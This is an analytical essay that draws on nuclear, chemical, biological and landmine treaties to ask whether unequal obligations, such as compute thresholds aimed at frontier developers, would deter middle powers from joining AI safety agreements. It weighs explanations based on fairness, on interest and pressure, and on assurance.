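# Do unequal obligations keep middle powers out of AI safety agreements?

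## The question, the five treaties and the kinds of unequal obligation

Arms control treaties are agreements in which states give up certain weapons, or certain steps toward making them, and usually accept some way of checking on one another. Since about 2023, governments and researchers have discussed a similar AI safety regime, a set of international commitments, binding or not, that would reduce severe risks from advanced systems. Many of the proposals, and several laws already in force, place their duties on developers of frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most of those developers are in the United States and China, so the obligations would be unequal from the start. The question is whether that inequality would keep out the middle powers, the other states whose participation affects whether an AI agreement works.

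Nuclear history gives a reason to doubt that unequal obligations keep countries out of treaties. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France are nuclear-weapon states because they (or in Russia's case the Soviet Union) had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire one. No other major arms control treaty is so plainly unequal in its text, yet the NPT has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The 1997 convention against landmines, which bans them for all its members alike, has 162.

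Three broad explanations account for why states join such treaties. The first is fairness, both distributive (a fair division of an agreement's benefits and burdens) and procedural (a fair say in how the parties make and apply it). The second is interest and pressure. A state may join because the treaty makes it safer, because a stronger state presses it to, or because others offer inducements, meaning aid, technology, security guarantees or market access. The third is assurance, a state's confidence that the other parties will keep their commitments. The NPT's large membership is compatible with all three, since a government can resent a treaty and join it anyway, but it suggests that unfair terms alone are not enough to drive states off.

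### Five treaties and their members

Four other treaties are useful comparisons because each applies one basic rule to all its parties. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) ban whole classes of weapon. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions, and the Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines. The five treaties differ widely in verification, meaning the inspections, declarations and monitoring that parties use to check compliance. The NPT relies on safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to establish that no one has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The CWC has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

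| Treaty | Opened; in force | Who must do what | Verification | Parties | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 1968; 1970 | Nuclear-weapon states must pursue disarmament; all others must not acquire nuclear weapons | IAEA safeguards, compulsory only for the non-nuclear states | 191 (2026) | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| BWC | 1972; 1975 | No party may develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons | No inspectorate; yearly reports by parties on themselves | 189 (November 2026) | Egypt and Syria (signed only), Israel |
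| CWC | 1993; 1997 | No party may develop, produce, hold or use chemical weapons; holders must destroy them | Declarations and OPCW inspections | 193 (late 2025) | Israel (signed only), Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan |
| CTBT | 1996; not in force | No party may carry out a nuclear explosion | Worldwide sensor network; on-site inspections only after entry into force | 179 ratified, 188 signed (July 2026) | United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran, Israel (signed only); India, Pakistan, North Korea |
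| Ottawa Convention | 1997; 1999 | No party may use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines | Yearly reports by parties on themselves | 162 (May 2026) | United States, China, Russia, India; five states have left |

The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, and the OPCW both count 193 parties to the chemical weapons treaty. The BWC figure of 189 comes from UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide by the UN's disarmament office for states that have not joined. Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026) gave the same number in November. The landmine total includes Lebanon, which acceded on 1 May. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit published the *Statement from the Convention President on Lebanon's Accession to Mine Ban Convention* (2026) in response.

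A total like this gives Tonga the same weight as India. The few states outside the NPT include three that built nuclear weapons, and the UN's count of 191 parties still includes North Korea, which built them too. The treaty arguably lacks the states whose membership would have changed most. A few states can also keep a treaty from taking effect. The test ban's text lists 44 states with nuclear technology that must all ratify it first. According to CTBTO (2026), the body preparing for the treaty to take effect, nine of them still have not, so the treaty is not in force despite 179 ratifications.

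A state may also stay out of a treaty without objecting to it. Djibouti and Eritrea have never joined the BWC, but UNODA estimates that membership would cost each of them only 21 dollars in contributions, and neither government seems to be holding out on principle. It is more likely that their ministries are small and have other priorities. Counting every absence as a protest would inflate the evidence for whichever explanation one favoured.

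### What it means to take part

Membership involves several decisions, spread over years. A government first signs the treaty, which shows that it intends to join and commits it not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it considers ratification. It then ratifies, often after a parliamentary vote, by depositing a formal document with the governments or office in charge of the treaty, and the treaty then ordinarily binds it. A state that missed the period for signing can accede, which has the same effect in one step. Afterwards, a member may accept or decline stricter obligations, and it may also leave the treaty.

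States sign a treaty without ratifying it, or later revoke their ratification, more often than the totals suggest. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria all signed the BWC before it entered into force in March 1975 and have not ratified it in the half century since. Russia ratified the test ban in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, but remains a signatory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Russia cited the American failure to ratify.

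A state can object to stricter obligations without facing the consequences of staying out of a treaty. The best-known example is the Additional Protocol, a tougher safeguards agreement that the IAEA's governing board approved in 1997 and that states may accept on top of their basic one. A country can refuse it and remain an NPT member in good standing. The BWC has a milder version. At a review conference in 1986, eleven years after the convention took effect, its parties agreed that they should file yearly reports to reduce suspicion of one another. The forms in use today cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, among other things. Because the reports were a later addition, a party's record on them is separate from its membership.

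The Ottawa Convention is the clearest recent case of states leaving a treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be parties on 27 December 2025, after the six months' notice that the convention requires. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, gave 10 January and 20 February 2026 as the dates for Finland and Poland respectively. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, called this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations rather than withdrawing. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, the other parties refused to allow this because the convention applies at all times, including during war.

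Anyone proposing a theory about unequal obligations therefore has to specify when the inequality is supposed to affect what states do. States might accept it when they join but object when asked to take on more obligations. They might also stay in the treaty and quarrel. The NPT's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, but the last-minute dispute was about Iran, so it is poor evidence that states resent the treaty's two classes of members.

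### Five kinds of inequality

People can mean different things when they call a treaty unequal. The simplest is formal asymmetry, in which the treaty text itself gives different parties different rights or duties. Under the NPT, for example, France may keep nuclear weapons while it pursues disarmament, but Germany may not build any.

Verification can be unequal too. The NPT's non-nuclear members must place all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, and IAEA inspectors visit their civilian plants only under voluntary agreements. The NPT combines unequal rights with unequal inspection, but a treaty could have either without the other.

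An identical rule may still burden some parties much more than others, which is called unequal effect. The test ban forbids nuclear explosions "by everyone, everywhere", as the CTBTO puts it. But states had carried out more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before it opened for signature, most of them American or Soviet. A government with data from hundreds of tests gives up less by accepting the ban than one that has tested a few times or never.

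Treaties can also give their members unequal access to benefits. Arms control treaties often promise technology in return for restraint. The BWC, for example, calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful biology. Members do not always receive equal shares, and suppliers can decide who gets what. This has already happened with AI. In June 2026 a United States export-control directive, on which US allies had no vote, required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes how Anthropic, unable to verify nationality in real time, suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

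The last kind concerns who writes the rules. The landmine ban is a surprising example, because it sets an equal rule and its admirers celebrated it as a defeat for the great powers. A coalition of smaller states and campaigners concluded it over American objections. But *Unequal power and the institutional design of global governance* (2013), a study of arms control institutions since 1945, points out that the coalition did so by keeping potential "spoilers" out of the process. By that measure, the negotiation was less egalitarian than the older UN talks on conventional weapons, in which the objectors had a seat.

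The same study sorts inequality differently, into hierarchy (members with different recognised rights), exclusivity (clubs that leave others out) and informality (loose arrangements outside treaty law). Its main finding is that new forms of inequality in arms control have replaced older ones or been added to them, but that arms control has not become steadily more unequal. For example, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, developed alongside the NPT, whose text creates no such group. If the finding is right, a negotiator who removes one asymmetry from an AI agreement should expect to find another elsewhere, perhaps in the supply of chips or in the committee that revises the rules.

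The study's three categories leave out rules that are uniform but affect countries unequally. This is a serious gap for AI, because most frontier-model rules take this form.

### Which states are middle powers

A middle power, as defined at the start, is a state other than the United States and China whose participation matters to whether an AI agreement works. This functional definition includes South Korea, a leading maker of the memory chips that AI processors need, and the Netherlands, where ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing chips.

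Other definitions of "middle power" conflict. Canadian and Australian diplomats took up the phrase in the 1940s to claim a larger role in the new United Nations than small states would have. Some scholars have since ranked countries by the size of their economies and armed forces and called those in the upper middle of the list middle powers. Others reserve the term for states that conduct themselves in a certain way, by mediating, building coalitions and working through international bodies. Norway does well on conduct but poorly on size, while Saudi Arabia is closer to the reverse. Governments also apply the label to themselves when it suits them. The Brookings paper uses it for Europe, Japan, South Korea and others without defining it, and much writing on AI policy also leaves it undefined.

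The functional definition is awkward too, because it includes Russia, which is on hardly any list of middle powers. It also makes which states count depend on the agreement, since a state that is indispensable to a rule on chip exports may be irrelevant to a rule on testing models. That is acceptable as long as nobody assumes that middle powers form a bloc with one view.

A state's rank also changes from field to field. The United Kingdom and France are privileged under the NPT, but in AI they rank with Japan and Germany, which the NPT bars from having nuclear weapons. France's leading developer, Mistral, trains its own models, but Brookings describes its growing reliance on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers. India has stayed outside the NPT, belongs to the CWC on the same terms as everyone else, and is a middle power in AI. Only the United States and China have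 the stronger position both under the NPT and in AI. A British official may therefore defend unequal rights at a nuclear conference and complain about them at an AI summit, while serving British interests at both. So a country's record on nuclear inequality is a weak guide to what it will accept in AI.

### Compute thresholds and the direction of restraint

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. For ordinary language models a common estimate of the total is

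training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the word fragments in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which falls below the line of 10²⁵ that the European Union wrote into its AI Act. Make the model five times larger and double the text, and the total is 6 × 10²⁵, well above it. Legislators like the measure because a developer can work it out in advance, and because it follows cost and, more loosely, capability.

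Thresholds also cover few developers because reaching them is expensive. A single AI chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 8,000 years to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. To finish in four months, a developer would have to run roughly 25,000 of these chips at once, with enough power and engineers to support them. Newer, faster chips reduce that number, but the leading firms also train larger models. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than 700 billion dollars on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, while the EU's programme for large AI computing centres has up to 10 billion euros of public money. South Korea's science ministry, which Brookings cites, counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. "Notable" is a looser standard than any legal threshold, so the gap above a high threshold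 is probably wider.

A threshold names no country but is still very unequal in effect. Unlike the NPT, it restrains the leaders rather than the followers. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons give up the option of acquiring them and accept inspections, while the five that were ahead in 1967 keep their arsenals for the time being. An AI threshold puts the testing, reporting and expense on the leaders. A middle power with no developer above the threshold carries none of the direct burden and gets some of the safety, so on a simple view of distributive fairness it should welcome the arrangement. The CWC is a closer parallel than the NPT, since the duty to destroy stockpiles fell most heavily on the United States and Russia, which had declared the largest.

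The simple view holds when a threshold triggers a duty, such as a safety test, but not when it works as a ceiling. If an agreement forbade all training above some amount of compute, the leaders would keep the models they had already trained and the know-how they gained, while everyone else would have to stay below the limit. The date of the ban would then divide countries as 1 January 1967 does in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even a threshold that only triggers a duty puts latecomers at a disadvantage over time, because a developer in Seoul or Paris that grows past it has to meet requirements its American rivals did not face when they were the same size.

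This limits what can be inferred from the NPT. The fact that 186 states accepted a treaty that restrained them doesn't establish that middle powers will accept one that restrains somebody else, because the NPT mainly needed the followers' consent, while a rule on the leaders needs the leaders' consent. The test ban, for example, is still not in force after thirty years, and the United States, China and Russia are among the states that must still ratify it. A middle power weighing such an agreement may care less about how the burdens are divided than about whether the two states carrying most of them will comply.

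## The view that unfair obligations drive states away

Some arms control scholars think the division of burdens matters a great deal, because governments that feel cheated by an agreement do less for it. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald made the fullest case for this view in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013). Harald Müller, then director of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, and Cecilia Albin, a scholar of international negotiation, supplied much of the reasoning. These scholars' chief example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

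On this view, states judge agreements partly by fairness. They tolerate unequal terms while there is a principled reason for them, such as a promise that the inequality will end. If such a promise is not kept, the agreement loses legitimacy, meaning the general belief that a rule is proper and ought to be obeyed. States then participate less by refusing to join, turning down stricter obligations or leaving. The evidence for these three kinds of refusal is very uneven.

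### Why a government would care about fairness

In a commentary on the Hiroshima Report, a regular assessment of how well states keep their nuclear commitments, Müller argued that it is wrong to think states only maximise wealth and power. He cited brain research, evolutionary biology, child psychology and experimental economics, among other fields, as evidence that people become angry and aggressive when someone denies them what they think they are owed. In the ultimatum game, a well-known experiment, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Players often refuse small shares even though refusing costs them money. A state that turned down a useful treaty because it found the terms insulting would be doing much the same.

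Müller gives too little argument, though, for inferring how governments react to unfairness from how people do. Lawyers, budgets or rival ministries may outweigh a minister's indignation. Newspapers and voters can also make it worse. In 2013, South Korea wanted the United States to lift a ban on South Korean uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing. Tannenwald recounts that when the talks stalled, South Korea's leading daily nicknamed the American negotiator the "non-proliferation Taliban".

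Albin argues that arms control agreements last only if they balance the essential concerns of all the parties, since no state will stick for long to a deal that makes its rivals safer at its own expense. This reasoning does not depend on states being angry about unfair terms. She also observes that parties judge fairness partly by whether the others comply, and by whether verification would catch them if they did not. This makes fairness hard to separate from assurance that others will comply. When Egypt complains that the nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed, it is objecting to both an unequal burden and a broken promise. If Egypt then cooperated less, either unfairness or a lack of assurance could explain it.

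### The bargain behind the unequal terms

Tannenwald argues that international rules can demand more of some states than of others if there is a principled basis for the difference. In the NPT that basis was a bargain. In return for the non-nuclear states' restraint, Article VI committed the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and Article IV recognised every party's right to peaceful nuclear technology. *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?* (Pretorius and Sauer, 2022) reports that, even with these promises, a quarter of the UN's members voted against the treaty or abstained in 1968. The negotiators also included a right to withdraw and a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty would continue, both as ways to put pressure on the nuclear powers. The parties gave up the leverage of a time limit in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely.

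States disagree about what the bargain was, and so about whether anyone has broken it. Article VI sets no date, so the nuclear powers can say they are honouring it, while most other parties read it as a promise to disarm. Christopher Ford, one of the critics Tannenwald answers, denies that there was ever a balance to upset. In New Paradigms Forum's *Assessing the NPT Debates So Far*, he wrote that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was the treaty's overriding goal and that the non-nuclear states perhaps gained most from it. He says that American diplomats developed the idea of three "pillars" (non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use) as a slogan in the 1980s.

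Ford may be right about the drafting history, but the fairness view is about how governments behave, which depends on what they think they were promised. For a similar reason, Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (2000), in *Is Distributive Justice a Necessary Condition for a High Level of Regime Robustness?*, judged treaty systems by their members' own bargain rather than by an outside theory of justice. They defined a system as unfair when one side's part of the bargain becomes precise, binding rules while the other side's part stays vague. They concluded that the NPT was unfair because its members had repeatedly tightened the rules on inspections and exports but had done very little to spell out the duty to disarm.

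A cap on AI training that preserved the American and Chinese lead would face the same difficulty. To have a principled basis in Tannenwald's sense, it would need an end date or a stated benefit for other countries in return.

### What the non-nuclear states complain about

One of the four grievances Tannenwald lists is that the NPT leaves security unequally distributed. Some states have nuclear weapons, others (such as NATO members) are protected by an ally's, and the rest must rely on law and morality. This grievance affects some middle powers more than others. Germany, Japan and South Korea have American protection, while Egypt and South Africa do not. Pretorius and Sauer therefore limit their argument for leaving the NPT to states without a nuclear-armed ally.

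Non-nuclear states also object that nobody enforces disarmament. If inspectors catch one of them diverting nuclear material, the UN Security Council can act against it. But no agency monitors the disarmament of the five nuclear-weapon states, which have firmly rejected proposals to set up such monitoring.

The unequal duty to accept safeguards is a third source of resentment. Inspectors see a tiny fraction of the plants in the five nuclear-weapon states, and those visits are largely symbolic, since a country that already has the bomb has little reason to divert material in secret. For other states, inspections cost money and may expose commercial secrets. Stricter inspections would therefore add to a burden that the five mostly escape.

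The remaining grievance is that the right to peaceful technology seems to be shrinking. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so many arms control experts want fewer countries to have these plants and more to buy their fuel from international fuel banks. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would never enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and supporters of non-proliferation called the deal the "gold standard". Countries without such plants suspect that those with them are trying to stop others from getting them. South Korean leaders thought it especially unfair that Washington allowed Japan, another close ally, to do what it forbade South Korea to do.

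Müller also finds disputes over technology in the chemical and biological weapons treaties. He separates four points of disagreement: how much help suppliers should give, how to weigh that help against non-proliferation, whether it should follow need or market terms, and who belongs to the groups that write the export rules. Only the last is about procedure, so a developing country could join a suppliers' group and still think its share of the technology is too small.

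An American deal with India made the resentment worse. India had never joined the NPT and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 2005 the Bush administration offered it civilian nuclear trade, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception to its rules to allow this. India put its civilian plants under safeguards and kept its weapons. A state that had obeyed the treaty for decades might reasonably conclude that it would have gained more by staying outside. Pakistan asked for the same exception, did not get it, and then cited India's waiver as its reason for blocking talks on a treaty to stop the production of nuclear material for weapons.

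Tannenwald traces the grievances to one change in how the non-nuclear states see the regime. They thought they had joined a "transformation regime", a set of rules for moving to a world without nuclear weapons. They now think they are in a "status quo regime", which manages the existing division in the interests of the states that have the weapons. They could tolerate the inequality during the Cold War because they expected it to end, and she argues that it does have to end, even if that is a long way off.

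This would explain why the nuclear powers got so little credit for reducing their arsenals. By 2013 the United States and Russia had far fewer warheads than at their Cold War peaks. But the Obama administration had also committed to an expensive modernisation of the American arsenal, and Britain and France had signed a fifty-year pact to cooperate on maintaining theirs. For a government judging whether the inequality is temporary, a fifty-year pact is better evidence than the number of warheads.

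### Refusing more without leaving

Tannenwald says most NPT members still think a non-proliferation regime serves their interests, and she does not claim that they are leaving the treaty. But they have been reluctant to accept stronger safeguards, tighter rules on withdrawal and shared arrangements for making nuclear fuel. They have also cared less about violations by Iran and North Korea than the United States would like.

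Müller's comparison comes closer to testing this view. American pressure for tighter export controls and stricter inspections angered both Washington's Western allies and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. The Western allies settled their differences with Washington through the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Additional Protocol. The same argument between the West and the non-aligned states blocked almost every attempt to strengthen the rules. Müller attributes this to a much wider "justice gap" in the dispute with the non-aligned states. But the allies also had American protection, advanced nuclear industries and seats in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so they may have settled because they had more to gain.

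At the 2026 review conference, the five nuclear-weapon states gave others a new reason to complain. They worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). But the conference broke down over Iran, and Russia, China and Iran then blocked its president's proposal for a purely procedural agreement on strengthening the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

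Some states may be disengaging from the NPT without formally leaving it. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* reports that delegations were smaller than usual and that only four countries sent a minister to give their opening statement. Disillusion could explain this, but so could the cost of a month in New York for a small foreign ministry that expected no result.

### The argument for leaving

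Pretorius and Sauer go further than Tannenwald and ask when non-nuclear states could legitimately abandon the NPT. They borrow three tests of legitimacy from the political theorist David Beetham: whether an arrangement is legal, whether its members' shared beliefs justify it, and whether members show their consent through their actions. Leaving passes the legal test because the treaty has a withdrawal clause. They think leaving is also justifiable, since the nuclear powers have not disarmed and decades of complaint at the treaty's conferences have changed little. A state that stays shows consent, and so helps to legitimise arsenals it objects to.

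Pretorius and Sauer also use the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", leaving a failing organisation, and "voice", staying and complaining. In 2017, 122 states voted for a new treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons for everyone. Its supporters stayed in the NPT but negotiated the ban elsewhere, without the nuclear powers, which they call "a form of exit without exiting". For a full exit, they imagine a large group of states with clean safeguards records leaving together and transferring their safeguards agreements to the new treaty. It would then be hard to dismiss these states as rogues, the way many dismissed North Korea.

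Critics reply that these states would lose their only legal leverage over the nuclear powers, and that some countries would build nuclear weapons if the NPT collapsed. Pretorius and Sauer answer that this leverage has achieved little and that most non-nuclear states would remain non-nuclear. They may be right about most states, but nobody can check that in advance, and a few exceptions could do great harm. They also concede that withdrawal has little official support. Their argument is about what states would be entitled to do, and it offers little evidence of what they will do. North Korea is the only state to have announced its exit, and most observers attribute that decision to self-interest.

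### Evidence from other negotiations

One treaty cannot show whether fairness matters in general, so Albin and Daniel Druckman compared ten bilateral and ten multilateral arms control negotiations in *Bargaining over Weapons*. Procedural fairness strongly affected how effective the bilateral talks were, although half of the ten cases accounted for most of the effect. They found no such effect in the multilateral talks, where distributive fairness was associated with more substantial agreements.

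An AI agreement that included middle powers would be multilateral, so this result suggests that a role in the negotiations may not be enough to win them over. How the agreement divides benefits and burdens may matter more. But the result is only a correlation across ten cases, and causation could run the other way, since negotiators with more to offer can more easily give everyone a fair share.

The study also measures the agreements reached, not whether states join them or stay in. Albin and Druckman's *Negotiating effectively*, a companion study of environmental talks, defined effectiveness by the extent of agreement, the time taken to reach it and how comprehensive the result was. A treaty could do well on all three and still fail to attract ratifications, or lose members twenty years later.

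Caroline Fehl's *Unequal power and the institutional design of global governance* documents recurring inequality in global governance. She attributes it to states adapting their institutions to changes in power and moral expectations, within limits set by existing institutions. If unequal arrangements keep reappearing and states keep working within them, unfairness alone does not seem to drive governments away.

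Fehl's study does not try to explain why particular states accept or reject unequal rules. The description of her wider project, PRIF's *Institutionalized Inequality in Global Governance*, offers the hypothesis that acceptance depends on costs and benefits, on how institutions respond to demands for justice, and on past choices that are hard to undo. Fehl also notes that an exclusive club needs more power, such as control of a technology, to enforce its rules than a formal hierarchy does. Müller expects export clubs to give way to negotiated global rules as technical skill spreads. Both points suggest that excluded states gain bargaining power when they can make the technology themselves, whether or not concern about fairness has grown.

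### Are the complaints a cover for weapons ambitions?

Conservative critics of arms control think governments base their decisions about building nuclear weapons on security. They argue that India, Iran and North Korea would have wanted nuclear weapons no matter how faithfully the United States had kept its promises. One critic called the complaints "a cynical rationalization for the destabilizing pursuit of dangerous capabilities".

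Tannenwald replies that states which are not seeking nuclear weapons regularly make the same complaints. Events since have supported her. After the 2026 conference, Ireland issued a statement on behalf of itself, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa that criticised the nuclear-weapon states for their inflexibility. OpenCanada reports that Canada, a NATO member, had opened the same conference by calling for "real accountability" on disarmament. Ireland, New Zealand and Canada seem very unlikely to be preparing an excuse to build nuclear weapons.

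This answers the charge that the complaints are only a cover for weapons programmes, but it does not rule out other self-interested motives. South Korea wanted enrichment partly so that it could become a global nuclear supplier. Tannenwald argues that states withhold cooperation because new measures are unfair, and quotes a Brazilian delegate who urged the parties not to increase the imbalance between nuclear and non-nuclear states. But Brazil enriches uranium, so stricter inspections would burden it more than most countries. Tannenwald acknowledges that security and economic interests may play a part.

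Even a sincere complaint may not change what a state does. If it did, one would expect governments to cooperate more when the nuclear powers disarmed. Critics point out that American and Russian arsenals shrank considerably without any visible rise in support for non-proliferation. Jeffrey Knopf replies in the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013) that non-nuclear states look for signs that the weapons will eventually be eliminated, and care less about how many remain.

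That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test unless its supporters say beforehand which signs would count. Knopf names one, American ratification of the test ban, which still has not happened. He considers unfairness the strongest reason to expect a link between disarmament and support for non-proliferation, but he expects the effect to be modest. He also notes that disarmament could instead encourage proliferation, since allies that lost confidence in American protection might want their own weapons.

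If grievances were steadily eroding the treaty, nuclear and non-nuclear states should also be moving apart in what they say. *Is the NPT unraveling?* (Barnum and Lo, 2020) tested this on countries' statements to review conferences, using Wordfish, a statistical method that places texts along a scale according to the words they use. The resulting scale ran from non-proliferation to disarmament, and the paper found little evidence that the two groups were diverging. This counts against the idea that resentment is pushing the treaty towards collapse, but it does not show that the resentment is mild, because the two groups could have been far apart all along.

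The NPT's survival is the hardest fact for the fairness view to explain. Hasenclever and his colleagues considered the claim that only fair regimes can be highly robust. A single clear counterexample would refute it, and they thought the NPT might be one. The treaty was unfair by its own standards, yet it had survived the break-up of the Soviet Union, the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme and North Korea's first threat to leave. They called their case study sketchy and added that disputes about justice had played a part in most of the treaty's crises. But since they wrote in 2000, the nuclear powers have kept and modernised their arsenals, and only North Korea has left.

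In *Between Power and Justice* (2010), Müller called the non-proliferation regime "an amazing success story" but also wrote that the nuclear powers' refusal to disarm destroys its legitimacy. If both are true, states must stay in the regime in large part for reasons other than its legitimacy.

Tannenwald's narrower claim, that resentful members stay but refuse to do more, is compatible with all of this. Comparing states that share the grievance but have different amounts to lose would test it. A country with no nuclear industry gives up very little by accepting stricter inspections. If such countries refused as often as Brazil or Argentina, and kept refusing when others offered them something in return, unfairness would be the most likely reason.

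## The view that security, pressure and payment decide who joins

Most of the states that complain about the NPT's unequal terms still joined it, and some political scientists attribute this to interest and pressure. If they are right, a very unequal treaty can still attract nearly every state, as long as a powerful state wants the others to join and will spend the money and effort needed to persuade them.

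### American influence

Ireland and other states began calling for a non-proliferation treaty in the 1950s. The superpowers began drafting one only in the mid-1960s because they took longer to make their "strategic calculation" about the risks of widespread proliferation, as the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2021) notes. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), she argues that the non-proliferation regime then "needed the United States to become widespread".

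*Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* (Shaw, 2022) describes a theory in which how hard Washington has to work depends on how "embedded" a state is in the American-led order, meaning how closely its preferences and values match American ones. Washington has four kinds of tool. Low-cost diplomacy is a message from an embassy or a word at the UN, while high-cost diplomacy is a direct request from one national leader to another. Inducements include help with civil nuclear power, and coercion includes threats to withhold aid. A close partner should need only low-cost diplomacy. Less aligned states should need a leader's request or an inducement, and only hostile ones should need coercion.

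*Slow but Successful US Promotion of the NPT* (Gibbons, 2022) applies the theory to Japan, which joined the treaty in 1976, Indonesia (1979), Egypt (1981) and Cuba (2002). Gibbons finds American diplomacy decisive in all four cases. Domestic economic interests are also consistent with parts of the Japanese and Egyptian cases, and security concerns contributed to Indonesia's delay.

Cuba is the most surprising case, since it had opposed the NPT for more than three decades. In 2002 John Bolton, then a State Department official, made an unsubstantiated claim that Cuba had a biological weapons programme. Cuba joined the treaty that year, while Washington was preparing for war with Iraq. As Shaw points out, a theory based on security would predict that a threatened state would stay out, and North Korea did announce its withdrawal a few months later. But North Korea had a weapons programme to protect,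 while Cuba had no nuclear weapons to give up, so joining was an easy way for Cuba to appease Washington.

Gibbons tests her theory against a security explanation, which she defines narrowly as states joining because their neighbours or adversaries do. Egypt joined although Israel had not, and Japan joined although China had not, so security in this sense explains neither decision. Another review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* objects that Egypt wanted American military aid and that Japan received stronger assurances of American defence. A state that gives up a weapons option in return for a patron's protection is surely acting for its security, so American influence and security are hard to tell apart in these two cases. They are easier to separate for Trinidad and Tobago, which the United States also lobbied and which had no obvious security reason to join or stay out.

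Lauren Sukin (2023), in a review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, raises other problems with the theory. Israel is close to the United States but has never joined the treaty. South Korea was an important ally in the 1970s, yet the United States threatened to withdraw military support from it. In Gibbons's theory, it uses that tool only against hostile states. Sukin also thinks Gibbons underrates the role of other countries in getting states to join. The Soviet Union brought in its own allies, and Mexico helped make the treaty's bargain attractive to states without nuclear weapons.

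### A general treaty and separate deals

In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) uses a model to explain why the superpowers needed a treaty if they could bribe and threaten states one by one. The model treats the NPT as a contract in which the superpowers compensate other states for forgoing nuclear weapons, and those states differ in how much compensation they require.

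Each seller has a local rival. Let z be the strength of the rivalry and c the cost of building nuclear weapons. If neither state arms, both get 0, and if both arm, both get −c. If only one arms, it gets z − c and its rival gets −z. The superpowers offer a reward, a, for joining and threaten a penalty, d, for staying out. A state joins if

a ≥ z − c − d.

With a rivalry of 10, a weapons cost of 4 and a penalty of 1, the reward must be at least 5. If the penalty rises to 3, a reward of 3 is enough. The condition is the same whether or not the rival joins, so the reward needed does not depend on confidence in the rival.

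A single treaty costs less to negotiate than separate deals, but it has to offer every member what the most reluctant one demands. Suppose ten countries need rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and each agreement costs 3 to negotiate. One treaty for all ten costs 103, because every country receives 10. Ten separate deals cost 85, because each country receives only what it needs. A treaty for the three countries that need the least, with separate deals for the other seven, costs 82, less than either. If the superpowers value each country's restraint at only 12, they will leave out the country that needs 10, because its deal would cost 13 including negotiation.

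Verdier sorts real countries in the same way. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco had little interest in the bomb and joined quickly on the treaty's general terms. Others gave up the option only in return for something extra, such as NATO's protection for Norway or American mediation and money for Ukraine and Kazakhstan. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out because persuading them to join would have taken more than other countries were willing to give.

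An agreement that penalizes states more heavily for staying out also needs heavier penalties for cheating, because pressure brings in states that would rather not join and have the most reason to cheat. An agreement that gains many members through coercion may therefore need more verification than one with fewer, willing members.

Verdier tested the model on ratifications by 157 states, leaving out the five nuclear-weapon states. He used a Cox model, which estimates how different factors changed the rate at which the remaining states ratified. A long-running rivalry with another state lowered the rate by 41 per cent, and a formal defence guarantee from a superpower raised it by 71 per cent. A large increase in American aid per person (one standard deviation) raised it by only 4 per cent. Richer and more populous states, which could more easily afford nuclear weapons, were slower to ratify.

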